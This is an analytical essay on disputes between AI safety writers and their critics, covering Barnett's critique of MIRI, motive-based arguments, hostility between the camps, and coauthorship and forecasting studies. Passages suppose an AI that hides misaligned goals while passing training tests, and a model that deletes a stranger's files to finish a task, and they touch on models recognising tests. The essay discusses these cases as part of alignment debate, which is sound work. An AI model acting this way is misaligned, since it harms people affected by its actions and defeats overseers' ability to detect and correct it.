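Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of, and that anyone who concluded otherwise "by clever textual close reading" must have made a mistake. But Barnett hadn't attributed that view to him. Barnett quoted two sentences from his own post stating that MIRI never held it, and guessed that Yudkowsky was answering "a stock character" based on other critics. Another reader added that GPT-4 isn't a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky's expectations of superintelligence were irrelevant.

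Part of Yudkowsky's reply to Barnett is a straw man. It attributes to Barnett the claim that MIRI expected AI not to understand people, which Barnett had said he wasn't making, and refutes that. The rest of the reply is relevant. Yudkowsky explained that the complexity of human values makes it harder and riskier to get them into an AI's *preferences*, whatever the AI can predict. He compared GPT-4's progress to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful parts but wouldn't solve the main problem.

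Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, went through Barnett's quotations one by one, but at first he too argued that MIRI had never said the problem was getting AI to understand human values. Barnett explained the distinction again in a comment and added more explanation to his post. Bensinger thanked him for the "helpful clarification" and replied instead that he didn't think MIRI had ever considered specification an important part of the alignment problem. Barnett's post now opens with a warning that he is not saying MIRI expected AI to fail to understand human values. The distinction was in the post before Bensinger replied, but it was easy to miss, and one commenter admitted missing it on a first reading.

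### What the older texts support

Barnett and Bensinger both quoted MIRI's earlier writing at length. In the table, a "utility function" is the rule an AI uses to score outcomes, Arbital is a website with articles on alignment, many by Yudkowsky, and Soares is Nate Soares of MIRI.

| Older text | In Barnett's favor | In MIRI's favor |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's story of the genie | The wish leaves out most of what the wisher values | A 2011 paper with the same example says the problem is the AI's utility function |
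| Yudkowsky's 2016 talk | Programmers cause a disaster by choosing smiles as the AI's goal | The AI speaks English and realizes they don't want what it is planning |
| Soares's 2016 paper on learning values | Safely extracting people's preferences "would be no easy task" | A machine that understands its designers "would not necessarily act as intended" |
| MIRI's 2017 research agenda | Writing out people's full intentions is "implausible if not impossible" | Building an AI that can work out the intended goals is "not sufficient" |
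| Soares's 2017 talk | An enchanted broom floods a room because its goal leaves things out, which he calls "pretty realistic" | He also lists getting the AI to pursue the right goal as critical work |
| Arbital | A function that outputs people's true values "probably solves the whole problem" | It asks for those values "in all its glory", not an ordinary person's judgment |

The right-hand column shows that MIRI did not expect a powerful AI to be ignorant of what people want, as Barnett had said all along. The left-hand column supports his further claim that MIRI treated specification as a hard problem in its own right. Bensinger's statement that MIRI never considered specification important is hard to reconcile with Arbital. It also conflicts with his earlier comment in the same discussion that MIRI had adopted the term "value specification" in 2014 for "a smallish but nontrivial part of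 the problem". He added that MIRI had probably used the term in a needlessly confusing way.

Soares thought that choosing something worth optimizing for was less than a fifth of the alignment problem. But he usually began by explaining how complicated and fragile human values are, because most audiences needed to hear that first. Anyone who judged MIRI's priorities by its introductory talks would therefore have overestimated how much of the difficulty it saw in choosing what to optimize for. This helps explain the difference between what MIRI wrote and what its researchers say they believed.

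Barnett's case is weaker on the standard that a specification has to meet. He counts one as adequate if it matches an ordinary person's judgment, and he supports this with Yudkowsky's remark in the genie essay about describing "all the judgments you would make". The standard on Arbital was much higher. Barnett's own post also describes the problem as finding a utility function "that can be optimized safely". This is much stricter than matching ordinary judgment, because a function can give sensible answers to ordinary questions and still go badly wrong when a powerful AI searches for whatever scores highest. Barnett probably added those words later, since they weren't in the definition when he quoted it to Yudkowsky.

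Judging by the older texts, Barnett described MIRI's past claims more accurately than Yudkowsky described Barnett's post, and GPT-4 was evidence that part of the problem was easier than MIRI had made it sound. But the texts don't show that MIRI would have accepted an average person's moral judgment as a solution.

Barnett also suggested that MIRI had expected AI to learn language only shortly before it became extremely powerful. In 2010 someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." Other readers pointed out that the exchange was about how quickly AI would progress, not how hard it would be to align. Yudkowsky's remark supports Barnett's suggestion about timing, and Bensinger agreed that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted such good language models so early. But the remark doesn't support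 another commenter's stronger claim that Yudkowsky thought poor understanding before superintelligence was "a major part of the problem".

### The disagreement that remained

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz posted a draft summary of Barnett's argument in the comments before publishing it. He accurately reported that Barnett thought GPT-4 should make people more optimistic about alignment, but wrongly said Barnett had described MIRI's researchers as "being dense". A reader objected that Mowshowitz had missed the distinction between understanding and specification.

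Mowshowitz's counterargument still works against the original. Developers trained GPT-4 on people's reactions to its answers, so in his view it had learned to predict which answers people would approve of after limited thought. He accepted that this mostly works for now, but argued that a far more powerful AI that pushed hard for such approval could find outcomes that people would endorse at first and regret later.

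Soares made a similar point but kept to Barnett's actual claim. He thought the hard part was identifying what is "robustly worth optimizing for", which he didn't think ordinary people could state directly either. He thought careful people might do so indirectly, for example by telling an AI to find out what humanity would want after much more reflection. But he feared that if the AI relied on GPT's model of a human, small errors in that model would lead to large differences in the outcome.

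When Barnett asked for a testable prediction, Soares offered one that he considered only loosely relevant. He didn't expect the next generation of models to invent such indirect methods if developers trained them only on writing from before 1991. This experiment would test whether a model can think of the idea, not whether it would be a safe guide for a superintelligence.

Bensinger asked what GPT-4 added, since an AI could already ask a human what is good. Another reader answered that a human on the phone is slow and knows little about the AI's situation, while developers could build in a language model that follows the AI's reasoning. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't help if the AI has no reason to act on the answer.

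Commenters who shared MIRI's view gave a reason to think it is harder to make an AI care about what people want than to make it understand what they want. Training tends to correct false beliefs because they lead to mistakes, but an AI with the wrong preferences may make none. One commenter imagined an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and believes that pleasing its programmers will help it do so. In training, it would behave just as well as an AI that wanted the same things as its programmers.

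An optimistic reader replied that developers decide what training rewards. If half of the examples test whether a model acts well, training penalizes bad preferences as much as false beliefs. The pi example is still a problem, because that AI would pass the tests. Carlsmith, Belrose and Pope were arguing about whether training is at all likely to produce such an AI.

Vojta Kovarik, who also defended MIRI, conceded more to the optimists than Yudkowsky did. He wrote that current language models "do care about our preferences", but that the problem had always been to make *powerful* AI care robustly. Such an AI would have to not care about anything that conflicts with those preferences, apply them correctly in new situations, and keep doing so under much more pressure. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could, without adding filters, make models that users couldn't trick.

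The dispute over which evidence counts continued after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the book relies on "vague theoretical arguments" and parables. They chose it because AI safety writers have no standard argument and the book comes closest to one. That is a reasonable choice, but Pope had placed Yudkowsky at the pessimistic extreme of the field, so refuting the book would do little to challenge more moderate estimates, including Pope's own 5%.

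From the safety side, *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* criticizes another reviewer of the book for drawing too many conclusions from current language models. But it also acknowledges that the reviewer says at the outset that they consider existential risk unacceptably high. This keeps readers from mistaking a critic of the book for someone who thinks AI is safe.

### What a failed test would show

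Suppose a model deletes a stranger's files during a test because that is the quickest way to finish its task. When the testers ask it separately whether deleting them would be wrong, it answers yes.

This result wouldn't refute Barnett's main argument, because he never claimed that a model would act on its moral judgments. It would count against anyone who cited him to show that models with good judgment will behave well. It would also support MIRI's claim that knowing and caring are different, though one model's behavior couldn't show that they would still differ in more capable AI.

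The result would be harder to reconcile with Pope's view. He wrote in 2023 that users were trying to get around ChatGPT's rules but the model itself was not. If later models deleted fewer files, that would fit his expectation that alignment methods will keep working as AI improves, unless those models had merely learned to recognize a test.

A failed test also wouldn't settle the dispute over counting arguments. An AI can misbehave to finish a task without having a long-term plan to gain power, so misbehavior in a test isn't necessarily scheming. Belrose and Pope were also criticizing a particular reason to expect scheming, and counting possible goals could be a bad way to predict it even if developers did find a schemer.

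## Explaining a view by its holder's motives

Yudkowsky and Barnett disagreed about what each had written, but both were trying to answer an argument. Some writers instead explain an opponent's view by her motives. When a critic argues that language models don't understand what they write, for example, a writer might reply that she is bitter, protecting her status or in denial. Such a reply can state the critic's view accurately, so it isn't a straw man, but readers don't learn from it whether the view is true. It does less harm if the writer also answers her argument.

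### When a motive is evidence

Suppose Dr. Lind, the imaginary critic of medical chatbots, says she has read confidential transcripts in which one chatbot often gave dangerous advice. Nobody else can see the transcripts, so listeners have to decide how much to trust her.

Suppose a listener starts out 50% sure that this chatbot is dangerous. A neutral doctor would report danger 90% of the time if it was there and 10% of the time if it wasn't, so after such a report the listener should be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, sure. But if a rival company secretly pays Lind, and she would report danger 90% of the time either way, the listener should stay at 50% after hearing her report. The payment makes her report useless as evidence, but it is no reason to conclude that the chatbot is probably safe.

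If Lind publishes the transcripts, readers can count the dangerous answers themselves, so her motive matters much less. Her motive is still a good reason to ask whether she published all of the transcripts.

In the AI debate, the closest match to the secret transcripts is an executive's description of their company's unreleased model. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) lists reasons a company might want people to fear its technology: the fear makes its products sound powerful, helps it recruit and attract investors, and can lead to rules that burden smaller competitors. Private advice to governments raises a similar problem because the public can't read it, so it is fair to ask who pays the adviser. Critics have accused the AI safety camp of mishandling conflicts of interest among political advisers.

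These reasons are much weaker against an academic who publishes an argument about extinction. Bristow and colleagues also write that well-meaning academics can promote corporate interests without intending to when they talk about existential risk. Some AI ethics critics want safety writers to admit this whether or not the risk is real, and a safety writer could admit it and still be right about the risk.

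### Professional resentment

In a May 2026 Medium post, Emily Bender addressed the claim that she is bitter because language models made her field obsolete. She attributed it to social media in general, not to a particular AI safety writer.

Resentment of ChatGPT can't explain why Bender adopted her view. She had been arguing publicly about meaning and language models since 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and published the octopus article in 2020. Resentment could at most explain why she has kept the view. The charge has some basis, because ChatGPT did transform natural language processing. Researchers in the field have recalled in interviews that many of the problems they were working on disappeared almost overnight, and some doctoral students formed support groups. But even if Bender is resentful, her argument may be correct.

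Dan Kagan-Kans, who criticizes Bender at length in Transformer, doesn't attribute her views to bitterness. He traces them to a belief about knowledge that comes from her work in linguistics, and says she is entitled to her philosophy and knows the risks she is running. In a LessWrong discussion of those interviews, one reader blamed her for not changing her mind and another wanted to talk to her about it, but neither accused her of bitterness. Unless someone can name a safety writer who did, the accusation should be attributed to people on social media rather than to the AI safety camp.

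Kagan-Kans also offers a broader explanation of why academics are skeptical. Researchers who expected rapid progress tended to leave for companies, which had the computing power they needed, so those who stayed were more doubtful on average. Peer review is also slow enough that a published study may describe models a generation or two old. He thinks this split has probably made industry too optimistic and academia too skeptical. This explanation is less insulting than a charge of bitterness because it doesn't imply bad faith. Readers can also check part of it by looking at which models a study tested.

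### Status

Bristow and colleagues collected examples of AI safety writers dismissing the concerns of AI ethics critics. In September 2024, they revised the earlier version of their paper, *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI*, removing "dumb" from the examples and adding "pet issues."

| Dismissal | Version | Source they cite | About motives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dumb" | 2023 | Withheld | No |
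| Merely arguments about status | Both | A 2023 essay by Steven Byrnes | Yes |
| Politically one-sided "pet issues" | 2024 | Withheld | Partly |
| Less existentially serious | Both | Rolling Stone | No |

Readers can therefore trace only two of the four. The last comes from Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), which quotes Geoffrey Hinton's CNN remark about Timnit Gebru. Hinton didn't suggest why Gebru held her views.

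Byrnes wrote about motives in an essay whose title calls the claim that one problem distracts from another "a thinly-disguised fight over group status". But he first answers the distraction claim on its merits. He argues that nobody says talk of police incompetence distracts from police corruption, and that the two kinds of AI risk share causes and remedies. For example, the difficulty of seeing inside large models makes both kinds worse.

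He then suggests a possible motive for the claim. If governments act on extinction risk, people like Yudkowsky gain respect and people like Gebru lose it, and the public will then give less weight to whatever else Gebru says, including about bias. He doesn't think anyone reasons this way explicitly. He also tells his fellow safety writers not to cite extinction as a reason to neglect present harms.

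"Merely arguments about status" is therefore a poor summary of Byrnes's view. He applied the idea only to the argument that extinction talk is a distraction, and he treated the harms themselves as real problems. Bristow and colleagues widened his claim into a general dismissal of the critics' concerns.

Byrnes's theory also has a weakness, which a reader pointed out with a different police example. If a campaigner against police corruption found the newspapers full of stories about officers possessed by demons, the campaigner would call the stories a distraction because demons don't exist. Similarly, someone who thinks extinction risk is imaginary can call it a distraction without being motivated by status. Byrnes answered that people are usually more diplomatic about odd beliefs when they see the believers as allies. A climate scientist, for instance, might politely redirect an environmentalist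 who worships the Earth. The reader replied that Gebru thinks the safety camp does more harm than good, partly by helping OpenAI get started, and that her hostility makes sense given that belief. Byrnes may be right about the tone of some critics, but their stated beliefs explain most of what he set out to explain.

### Wishful thinking

The 2026 LessWrong reply to Narayanan and Kapoor attributes their essay's popularity mainly to wishful thinking. This is a claim about the essay's readers, not about why Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it, and the reply then argues the merits at length.

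Later the author accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's points about unreliable benchmarks and slow adoption are good, but says they made them with the implicit intention of playing down AI's impact. When they deny that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, the author accuses them of trying to pretend that AI is normal. The only evidence for either aim is Narayanan and Kapoor's argument itself, and their aims don't affect whether their points about benchmarks are good.

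Wishes and biases can also favor the other side. Bristow and colleagues mention that many people tend to see pessimists as intelligent and optimists as naive, which makes alarming stories about AI seem more credible. A skeptic could use this to explain the popularity of *AI 2027*. Both explanations could be true, and readers would still not know how fast AI will change the economy.

The LessWrong author makes better use of psychology in an example from chess. In 1968 the master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won 4–2 but lost the rematch a year later, and many people then decided that chess had only ever required brute force. The author presents this as a pattern of underestimating machines and then redefining intelligence. Anyone can check such a record, and it gives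 a reason to distrust similar predictions, though chess is only one game and Levy was right the first time.

### Deception

Kelsey Piper made a more serious accusation against Tyler Austin Harper in The Argument. After explaining how companies train chatbots and describing what Claude had done for her, she wrote that journalism like his was "intentionally diverting readers' attention" from something that deserved it. She had earlier called the idea that AI only predicts words "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that circulate among well-informed readers and are rarely technically false but always misleading.

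Piper spends most of her article arguing on the merits, and that argument doesn't depend on what Harper intended. If a finished chatbot does more than continue text, he was wrong whether or not he knew it. But she gives no evidence that he knew. She says he keeps promoting his article as a rebuttal to predictions about jobs, but someone who believed the article would do that too.

She even gives two innocent explanations. She says journalists are unusually good at writing, and AI doesn't yet write as well as some of them, so it impresses them less than it impresses programmers. She also finds that how seriously people take AI depends mostly on whether their daily work has led them to use it. Either would explain how an honest journalist could underestimate AI, and together they make "intentionally" harder to defend. She shouldn't accuse a named person of deceiving readers unless she has evidence,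 even in "Worst Take of the Week", a column that promises a rant.

Harper doesn't appear to have answered the charge in public. A reader who defended him under Piper's article questioned motives in turn, complaining that the constant messages about AI's importance sometimes felt like "a coordinated propaganda campaign".

Piper made a similar accusation against Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry. Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic* quotes her as writing that, at some point, pretending people's use of AI is a complete mystery "is just lying to your audience". She lists his doubts, including whether AI has any uses, whether the revenue figures are real and whether companies will build the planned data centers. She argues that someone who calls so many things impossible can no longer sort those claims by plausibility. That is a reasonable criticism of his method, but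 it counts against the charge of lying, because it implies that he is confused rather than saying things he knows are false.

### Denial

Kagan-Kans compares the autocomplete view of AI to climate skepticism. He writes in Transformer that the discussion on the left follows "climate-debate patterns set down 20 years ago by the right", in which people first say that something isn't happening, and then that it doesn't matter if it is.

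The comparison comes with an argument. Carbon dioxide warms the planet even though it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, because its molecules absorb infrared radiation in a way that nitrogen and oxygen don't. Likewise, "It only predicts the next word" describes a mechanism and doesn't show that the effects are small. The analogy is fair, and it would work even if everyone who held the autocomplete view were sincere.

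But the comparison also implies that people who hold this view are refusing to look. Kagan-Kans makes this explicit when he describes part of the left as "plugging its ears". That is fair to people who insist that AI is useless, given how much others now do with it, but unfair to those who accept that AI is useful and doubt that it will cause a catastrophe. Experts still disagree about the risk of catastrophe, whereas they agree that carbon dioxide warms the planet. One angry reader replied with objections that included energy use, extra work for employees and companies' use of people's data without consent. Most of these objections would matter more if AI were powerful.

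Another reader, a historian, said that scholars in the humanities worry mainly about what AI does to education, and compared it to giving students a calculator before they have learned to add. The historian also often heard colleagues say that ChatGPT gets everything wrong, and thought this was "just cope", a way of avoiding an enormous problem. So someone who shared the critics' concerns explained the views of some of Kagan-Kans's targets the same way he did.

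Kagan-Kans is more generous about why people distrust the technology industry. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing writer who rejects the autocomplete view, told him that the industry had damaged its credibility by spending years on cryptocurrencies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, said it looks strange to newcomers when executives build a technology they say might destroy the world: "Either they're complete psychopaths or they don't really believe that."

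This is a better use of motive, because it compares what executives say with what they do. But it overlooks the many people at AI companies who think that somebody will build superintelligence anyway and that the world will be safer if a careful company gets there first. They may be wrong, but they can sincerely believe in the danger and keep working.

### The same move from the critics

AI ethics critics also explain safety writers' views by their motives and circumstances. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Alex Hanna call artificial intelligence "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". Kagan-Kans answers that AI companies' revenues have been growing five- to tenfold a year and that ordinary people adopted ChatGPT faster than any earlier consumer technology. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team, told Rolling Stone India that people who fear extinction tend to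 be rich, white or male enough to escape structural inequality, and so think the biggest problem is whether AI could set off a nuclear weapon. Bristow and colleagues observe that members of many demographic groups take uncontrollable AI seriously, so demographics can't be the whole explanation. A rich man's fear may also be justified. Margaret Mitchell told Fortune that it was "a privilege" for Hinton to pass over present harms, and she was upset that he hadn't spoken out at Google after Gebru's departure. Hinton told Rolling Stone that he had no dealings with Gebru there and kept quiet because colleagues he trusted disagreed about what had happened. His silence has no bearing on whether machines could take over.

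### Which side is more hostile

In June 2023, shortly after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement about extinction, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that nearly all the hostility came from the AI ethics side. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with limited resources, and many of them work on AI risk. The commenter offered three pieces of evidence:

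- Gebru had posted a tweet that, as the commenter read it, implied that the philosopher William MacAskill was a eugenicist, and the commenter had seen nobody on her side object.
- Noah Giansiracusa, a professor, had attacked the safety camp in a thread of 26 tweets and then called for the two sides to come together.
- When the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone made a conciliatory gesture, Mitchell seemed puzzled by the idea that anyone in AI ethics was behaving in an extreme way.

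The commenter had seen nothing comparable from influential people in AI safety, and asked for counterexamples. On the first point, another commenter explained that MacAskill thinks prospective parents should wait a few weeks to conceive if a child conceived now would have terrible migraines. Some definitions of eugenics are broad enough to cover this, but the second commenter still thought that using the word without explaining it was misleading and unfair.

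In a later discussion on the forum, someone who had the same impression admitted that their sample was surely biased. Others replied that people were paying too much attention to a few loud Twitter accounts, and that most people who attend the FAccT conference aren't hostile. One participant thought it misleading to compare only what the two sides say about each other. This person argued that AI ethics researchers were responding to real harm, because people in AI safety had helped the companies that build large models. Another described telling colleagues in AI ethics that a few hardliners in AI safety would always consider work on justice and bias a trivial waste of time, no matter how they argued for it.

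The examples that Bristow and colleagues collected also look lopsided. They list seven kinds of insult or dismissal from the critics, including "fearmongering", "fetish" and comparisons to religion, and give a public source for each. Their 2024 version lists only three specific dismissals of the critics, one with its source withheld. This fits the claim that critics are more hostile in public, but it is weak evidence because they weren't trying to count such remarks.

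AI ethics critics complain most about being ignored, which a count of insults would also miss. Bristow and colleagues report that some critics struggled for years to get attention and funding, that companies penalized others for speaking up, and that some people in AI safety gloated about how much coverage their own ideas were getting.

Some of the harshest remarks come from people in neither camp. When Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said he would post less on Bluesky because discussing AI there was fraught, a left-wing journalist suggested chasing him "off the goddamn earth too". Ó hÉigeartaigh says people regularly call him a useful idiot for Big Tech. Such remarks show that talking about AI can attract abuse, but they aren't evidence of how AI ethics researchers behave.

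The forum's evidence is three years old and supports only the conclusion that in mid-2023 several prominent critics attacked the safety camp more personally on Twitter than its leading members attacked them. Piper's 2026 accusations of deception and lying are as personal as most of the remarks the forum commenters complained about.

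## What such summaries do to the divide between the camps

A misstated summary could widen the divide between AI safety writers and their critics in three steps:

1. Readers meet the summary and never open the original.
2. The critic sees bad faith in the misstatement, and stops replying or replies in kind.
3. Each side then learns what the other thinks mainly from its own writers, who repeat the misstatement.

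Dan Kagan-Kans's article in Transformer named Emily Bender as the main source of the left's "autocomplete" view of AI, and the replies to it show some of all three steps. But one exchange isn't enough to tell how much these steps matter. When researchers got people on two sides of the argument over extinction to understand each other, most of the disagreement remained, so misreading is probably not its main cause.

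### One article and three replies

In his mid-February 2026 article, Kagan-Kans argued that the left had "largely refused to engage seriously with AI" and was leaving the debate to the right. He made exceptions for Bernie Sanders and some other politicians, and for general-interest outlets such as The New Yorker. He accepted that there were "valid reasons to dislike" AI's "very existence", but complained that many people who dislike it also ignore what it can do. A writer for the socialist magazine Jacobin had already made much the same complaint in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI, capitalism and the x-risk*, writing that "by and large, the left isn't seriously engaging with AI".

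Gita Jackson replied within days in Aftermath with *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*. Jackson connected Kagan-Kans's article to a wider claim that the left hates technology, and answered that every leftist Jackson knows loves high-speed rail or mRNA vaccines. But Kagan-Kans hadn't made that wider claim, since he was writing only about AI. Jackson also took him to be saying that conservatives were ahead of the left as techno-optimists. He had written that the right was more alert "both to AI's opportunity and its danger", and had counted Steve Bannon's anti-technology wing as part of the right.

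Other parts of Jackson's reply address what Kagan-Kans wrote. Jackson quotes his argument that predicting the next word stops being simple when a system does it trillions of times, and answers that repeating simple math doesn't make it more than math. Jackson also points out that Kagan-Kans gave no evidence that training forces models to build representations of the world. Kagan-Kans could have cited the Othello experiment, which provides some evidence.

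In March, Jackson discussed the reply on the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, in the episode *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology w/ Gita Jackson* (2026). According to its description, the episode explains "why the left's hatred of AI is justified". That wording matches Kagan-Kans's earlier claim that the left treats AI as something to hate.

The technology journalist Brian Merchant had already dismissed the article in passing. About a week later he wrote a full rebuttal, *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He cited polls showing that more Americans are worried than enthusiastic about AI, local coalitions that are blocking data centers, majority support in several states for laws to restrain AI, and the public's cheers for actors and screenwriters when they went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He took Kagan-Kans to be accusing the left of ignorance, and because the left seemed so successful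 to him, he wondered whether such accusations were "motivated by a desire to change the very terms of the debate".

Other figures support Merchant's view of public opinion. The Nation (2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact over the next 20 years. According to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*, local opposition blocked or delayed 75 data center projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025.

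Merchant and Kagan-Kans were mostly answering different questions. Someone can help stop a data center while believing that chatbots are autocomplete, so the left could be winning over the public and still be wrong about what AI can do. Merchant's examples do count against Kagan-Kans's claim that the left's attitude leads it to wait for a financial bubble to burst instead of regulating AI. California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Merchant credits partly to the left, is an attempt to regulate AI. Merchant's suspicion about motives is weaker, because the Jacobin writer had made the same criticism from inside the left.

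Catherine Bracy's group, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning organizations that work on AI policy in California. In her Substack essay *The Critics are Right*, Bracy called Merchant's rebuttal persuasive but mostly sided with Kagan-Kans. She accurately summarized him as arguing that the left was dismissing AI's potential and so handing the political conversation to a right that takes it seriously. She went a little further than he did when she added that the left was becoming irrelevant to a public that sees AI as revolutionary.

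Bracy also confirmed one of Kagan-Kans's premises, writing that anyone who works on AI policy on the left has to admit that many people there think chatbots only trick users into seeing intelligence. Because she is part of the movement, her account is better evidence that the view is common than the handful of magazines Kagan-Kans quoted. But she thought both sides were wrong to make so much of the question, because AI is already changing society whether or not it ever matches human intelligence. She thought the left was gaining ground mainly because the AI industry was behaving so badly, and that the left's own message was too abstract, with phrases like "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism" that mean little to a parent worried about a child's chatbot.

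### Reading the summary instead of the text

Jackson told readers that "you do not have to read this blog". It is not known how many took this advice, but readers who took it still saw some of Kagan-Kans's own words, because the reply reprints several passages from the blog.

Kagan-Kans thinks the same thing happened to Bender. In Transformer, he says that most people who repeat the "stochastic parrots" argument know it only "thirdhand". He argues that they think they are talking about what AI can do and don't realize they have taken a side in an old philosophical dispute. He says they also don't know that Bender approves of some narrow uses of machine learning, such as spell-checkers. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence of what these people have read.

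Better evidence comes from Roytburg and Miller (2025), who want to bring the camps together. Their paper, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, cites "Stochastic Parrots" for a critique of the longtermist philosophy behind much AI safety research. The 2021 paper doesn't discuss longtermism. Gebru and Bender, who co-wrote it, criticized longtermism later, and Roytburg and Miller seem to have attributed those later views to the paper. They also cite support for the pause proposed in 2023 and the founding of Gebru's institute, DAIR, as signs that the two communities share a critique of unrestrained AI. They don't mention there that DAIR published a statement criticizing the pause letter. Neither mistake is hostile or affects their measurements.

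Readers can also misunderstand a text on their own. AI as Normal Technology reports a surge of interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. The essay argues that AI's effects will be slow even if the models keep improving quickly, but some of the new admirers apparently thought it had predicted that AI would stop improving.

### How critics respond

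Kagan-Kans's article drew both hostility and engagement. Jackson replied with insults. Merchant suspected Kagan-Kans's motives but still made a detailed case against him, and Bracy, who belongs to the movement the article criticized, largely agreed with him.

Earlier disputes were just as mixed. Gary Marcus called one of Scott Alexander's sentences a strawman, and Alexander changed a word. Matthew Barnett explained his argument again to Rob Bensinger, who thanked him and answered the clarified version. Narayanan and Kapoor stopped replying to the AI Futures Project point by point because they expected that any rebuttal they wrote would talk past Alexander in turn, not because they saw bad faith.

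Some of the hostility has nothing to do with summaries. In the spring of 2026, Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, had accused established AI safety groups of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people more committed to a pause. His complaint is about these groups' closeness to AI companies, and more accurate summaries wouldn't resolve it.

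The same article describes a conflict over priorities. Allies can disagree about which harm a bill should address first even when they understand each other perfectly. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a ban on new data centers until Congress passed laws on AI's safety, its economic gains and its effect on electricity prices. Sanders talked at length about the risk of extinction when he announced the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for harms such as deepfakes and electricity costs. Environmental and labor groups have far more supporters than groups that work on catastrophic risk, so environmental and labor concerns are likely to prevail when they conflict with concerns about catastrophic risk.

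### Learning about the other side from one's own

People on each side often hear about the other from writers they already agree with. Kagan-Kans quotes Bender and the writer Cory Doctorow from their published work, but none of the five people he quotes from his own reporting defends the autocomplete view, and the left-wing writer among them, Matt Bruenig, rejects it. Transformer later quoted a theory of "left-wing AI denial" from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Ball thought admitting AI's power would upset the left's picture of the technology industry as superficial and its people as thieves.

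The critics' audiences have similar sources. Bender and Alex Hanna begin an episode of their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2026), by promising to find "the worst" of AI hype and puncture it. They are open about this, and bad arguments deserve answers, but someone who learned about AI only from this podcast would rarely hear the best case for taking it seriously.

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a guide from an organization that studies automated decision-making, is more careful. It quotes longtermists directly, including the philosopher William MacAskill, and defines longtermism as the idea that effects on the far future should "dominate decision-making relative to present concerns". That fairly describes the view of the strictest longtermists, but a reader might wrongly conclude that worrying about extinction requires this philosophy, when many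 AI safety writers expect a catastrophe that would kill people alive today. The guide also uses a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to show that AI's leading proponents treat human-level AI as inevitable, but Altman says only that his company is confident it knows how to build such a system.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the two research fields are. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including FAccT. They kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms and that a language model judged relevant. Then they linked every pair of coauthors among the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers in the set.

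They found that 83.1% of these coauthorship ties joined people in the same field. The share was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure can be higher than both because a tie between the fields counts against each field's share but only once in the total. These percentages imply that of every hundred ties, about 47 were within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two. If the same researchers had chosen their coauthors without regard to field, about half of the ties would have been between fields.

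That is a large gap, but several details make it less stark:

- Some 51% of these authors had used terms from both fields. The three percentages fit together only if every tie is within safety, within ethics or between them, so this large middle group doesn't appear in them.
- "Safety" includes research on topics such as keeping a model reliable when its data change. Many people who work on this may have no opinion about extinction.
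- The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration would therefore exist without any divide.
- Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. The difference is real but modest.

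The study also can't show whether researchers read each other's work, since people can read a paper closely without working with the people who wrote it. It leaves out journals, preprints and company reports, and it wasn't designed to cover the journalists and bloggers who wrote many of the disputed summaries. It doesn't show that misstatements caused the separation, either. The fields grew out of different disciplines, which would keep many of their members apart even if every summary were accurate.

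### When opponents understand each other

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether better understanding would bring opponents closer. In its 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters had disagreed widely about the risk of extinction, and neither group persuaded the other. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before and hadn't had enough time to absorb them.

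In April and May 2023 the institute therefore brought together 22 people for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two groups of eleven. The skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

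The skeptics read essays that argue for taking the risk seriously, and most of them questioned AI risk experts in three one-hour sessions. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

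The table gives each group's median answers. An "existential catastrophe" means extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
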